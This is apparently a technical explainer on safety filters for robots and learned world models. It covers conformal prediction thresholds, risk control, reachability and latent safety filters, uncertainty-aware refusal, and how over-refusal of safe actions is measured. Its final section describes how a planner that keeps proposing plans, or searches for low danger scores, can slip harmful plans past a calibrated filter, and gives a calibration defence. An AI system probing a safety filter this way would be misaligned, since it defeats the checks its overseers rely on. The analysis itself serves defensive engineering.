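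For n harmful examples and a miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, n must be at least 1/α − 1. A 5% miss rate requires 19 harmful examples, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires 9,999. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove a lower bound on the share of safe cases that a rule based only on the order of the scores must refuse when it has fewer examples. With nine harmful examples, any such rule that guarantees a 5% miss rate must refuse at least half of all safe cases.

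The method can work well with enough examples. Luo and colleagues used it to warn drivers of dangerous situations, mostly with about 50 unsafe examples. The miss rate stayed within its limit on recorded driving, and in many of their tests fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

### What the 5% means

The guarantee is an average over the new case and the 99 cases used to set the threshold, and a particular set of 99 may be unrepresentative. If the cases are independent, there is a 44% chance that the filter's true miss rate is above 5%, and about a 5% chance that it is above 9%. An owner who wants to be at least 95% sure that this filter misses no more than 5% can use the second-lowest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-lowest.

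Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many failures at once, for instance on the first icy morning of the year.

The 5% is also not the chance that an allowed action is harmful. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions, and the filter misses exactly 5% of the harmful ones:

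| Harmful proposals | Danger score | Harmful actions allowed | Safe actions allowed | Harmful share of allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Good: refuses 10% of safe actions | 5 | 8,910 | 0.06% |
| 1% | Random: refuses 95% of safe actions | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| 30% | Good: refuses 10% of safe actions | 150 | 6,300 | 2.3% |

All three filters meet the guarantee, but with the random score, an allowed action is exactly as risky as an unchecked one. The last row has the same filter as the first, but allowed actions are about 40 times as likely to be harmful because the robot proposes harmful actions more often. To find the risk of an allowed action, an owner also needs to know how often the robot proposes harmful actions and how often the filter refuses safe ones.

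Conformal risk control, a later extension that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, can limit the chance that a proposal is both harmful and allowed. Engineers calibrate it on all proposals instead of only harmful ones. They choose a threshold for which (harmful proposals allowed + 1) / (total proposals + 1) is at most α, the chosen limit. With 9,999 recorded proposals and a limit of 0.1%, the filter may allow up to nine harmful ones. This bounds the average harm per proposal without any model of probabilities. A proposal in fog may still be far riskier than the limit, and the method can't identify such proposals unless the score distinguishes them.

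### Planning for the worst case

Some harms have no past examples to calibrate on. A model can still guard against them without probabilities by using a robust constraint, which rules out any action that could fail in a chosen set of futures.

Reachability analysis finds the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a wall is 45 metres ahead, the car has a margin of 5 metres. If the wall is 35 metres ahead, the margin is −5 metres and a crash is already certain. If the road might be icy and the engineers know only that braking will be at least 2 metres per second squared, the car needs up to 100 metres and should slow down much earlier. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes a general version of this calculation as a game in which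 one player tries to keep the system safe and an adversary tries to make it fail.

Latent safety filters apply the same idea to the representations in a learned world model. A classifier gives each represented state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then learns a value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst margin the robot will reach if it does its best from now on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The robot follows its normal plan while the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to a backup policy that maximizes V. Engineers usually label failures in advance, but *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new one with a picture while the robot is running.

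These values are only as reliable as the world model. In a simulation from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training data never showed a car entering a certain obstacle. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car did, it predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. Taking the maximum over actions makes such errors worse, because it selects the action with the best predicted outcome.

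### Treating ignorance as failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it. They train several networks to predict the next representation as a Gaussian. They then measure epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is large when the networks disagree. Calculating it requires normalized predictions, so UNISafe still uses probabilities, although it never calculates a probability of harm.

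They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, with 1,000 different starting conditions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
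| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third compared with a filter that used only labelled failures, and raised the success rate. Using total uncertainty, which includes ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of tasks unfinished. This supports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when deciding whether to refuse.

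A failure rate of 20% is still high, and the conformal step in UNISafe doesn't limit it. Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold on familiar trajectories, which limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar prediction for an unfamiliar one. They had no sample of unfamiliar dangers, so they couldn't calibrate how often the filter misses one, and they say the system as a whole has no guarantee.

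Networks can also agree when their predictions are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car in a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they all made the same mistake. Li and colleagues similarly object that epistemic uncertainty in classifiers shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even for inputs unlike any of those data. That is true when the familiar data determine every weight in the network. But the two theories about cups, which agreed about gentle grips, would still disagree about hard ones, and Bayesian guardrails rely on such disagreement.

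After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the model's error directly by comparing the predicted representation with the one it infers from the camera. It uses recent errors to draw a ball around the next prediction, then judges safety by the worst value of V in the ball. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that cars with earlier filters hit.

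Cao and Bansal set the ball's radius with adaptive conformal inference, which doesn't require exchangeable data. The method widens the ball after an error larger than the radius and lets it shrink after smaller ones. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the share of errors outside the ball over 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. They also cap the radius, which adds to the permitted share. The guarantee covers only this long-run average, so the errors outside the ball could all come in the few seconds that matter. The method also adapts only after errors occur, which is acceptable for small errors in predicted motion but not for accidents.

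### Refusing too often

A robot that refuses everything never misses a harmful action, so a miss rate means little without the share of safe actions refused. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how much of this refusal of safe actions comes from the representation. They group recorded actions into cells with similar representations and similar movements. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a harmful one. To refuse every harmful action in the records, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least this share of the safe ones.

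Suppose an encoder leaves out whether a cup is cracked, and the robot handles cracked and whole cups in the same positions. Every cell then contains some breakages, so the overlap is 100% and the robot can avoid breaking cups only by never picking one up. If the encoder included the cracks, the overlap could be zero. The conformal guarantee is equally valid for both encoders.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filters at the same conformal level on a camera-based robot navigation task. One used the planner's own representation, one added safety labels to the world model's training, and one used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. It can recover details that the planner's encoder drops if the camera captured them.

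Many filters switch abruptly from the normal plan to the backup. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) reports that correcting actions smoothly instead doubled the rate of completed tasks. Refusing helps only if the backup is safe. Mootz and colleagues therefore count an action as harmful if the backup could no longer recover after it, so the filter has to refuse while recovery is still possible.

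### When a planner looks for the gaps

Conformal guarantees are most likely to fail when a planner chooses the cases. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter on recorded harmful actions, and a planner then proposes plans until the filter allows one. If the planner tries 20 harmful plans and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A planner that searches for low danger scores can get harmful plans through even more often. If the filter uses the planner's own world model, an error that makes a plan look attractive may also make it look safe.

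Engineers can reduce the problem by calibrating on whole episodes with the planner running. They collect 99 episodes in which the planner proposes something harmful, record the lowest danger score of any harmful proposal in each, and use the fifth-lowest of those 99 scores as the threshold. In a new episode of the same kind, the chance that any harmful proposal gets through is at most 5%, however many plans the planner tries. But a new threshold changes which plans the filter refuses, and therefore what the planner proposes next, so later episodes may differ from the ones used for calibration. The engineers would have to collect new episodes with the new filter in place, and do so again whenever they retrained the planner.
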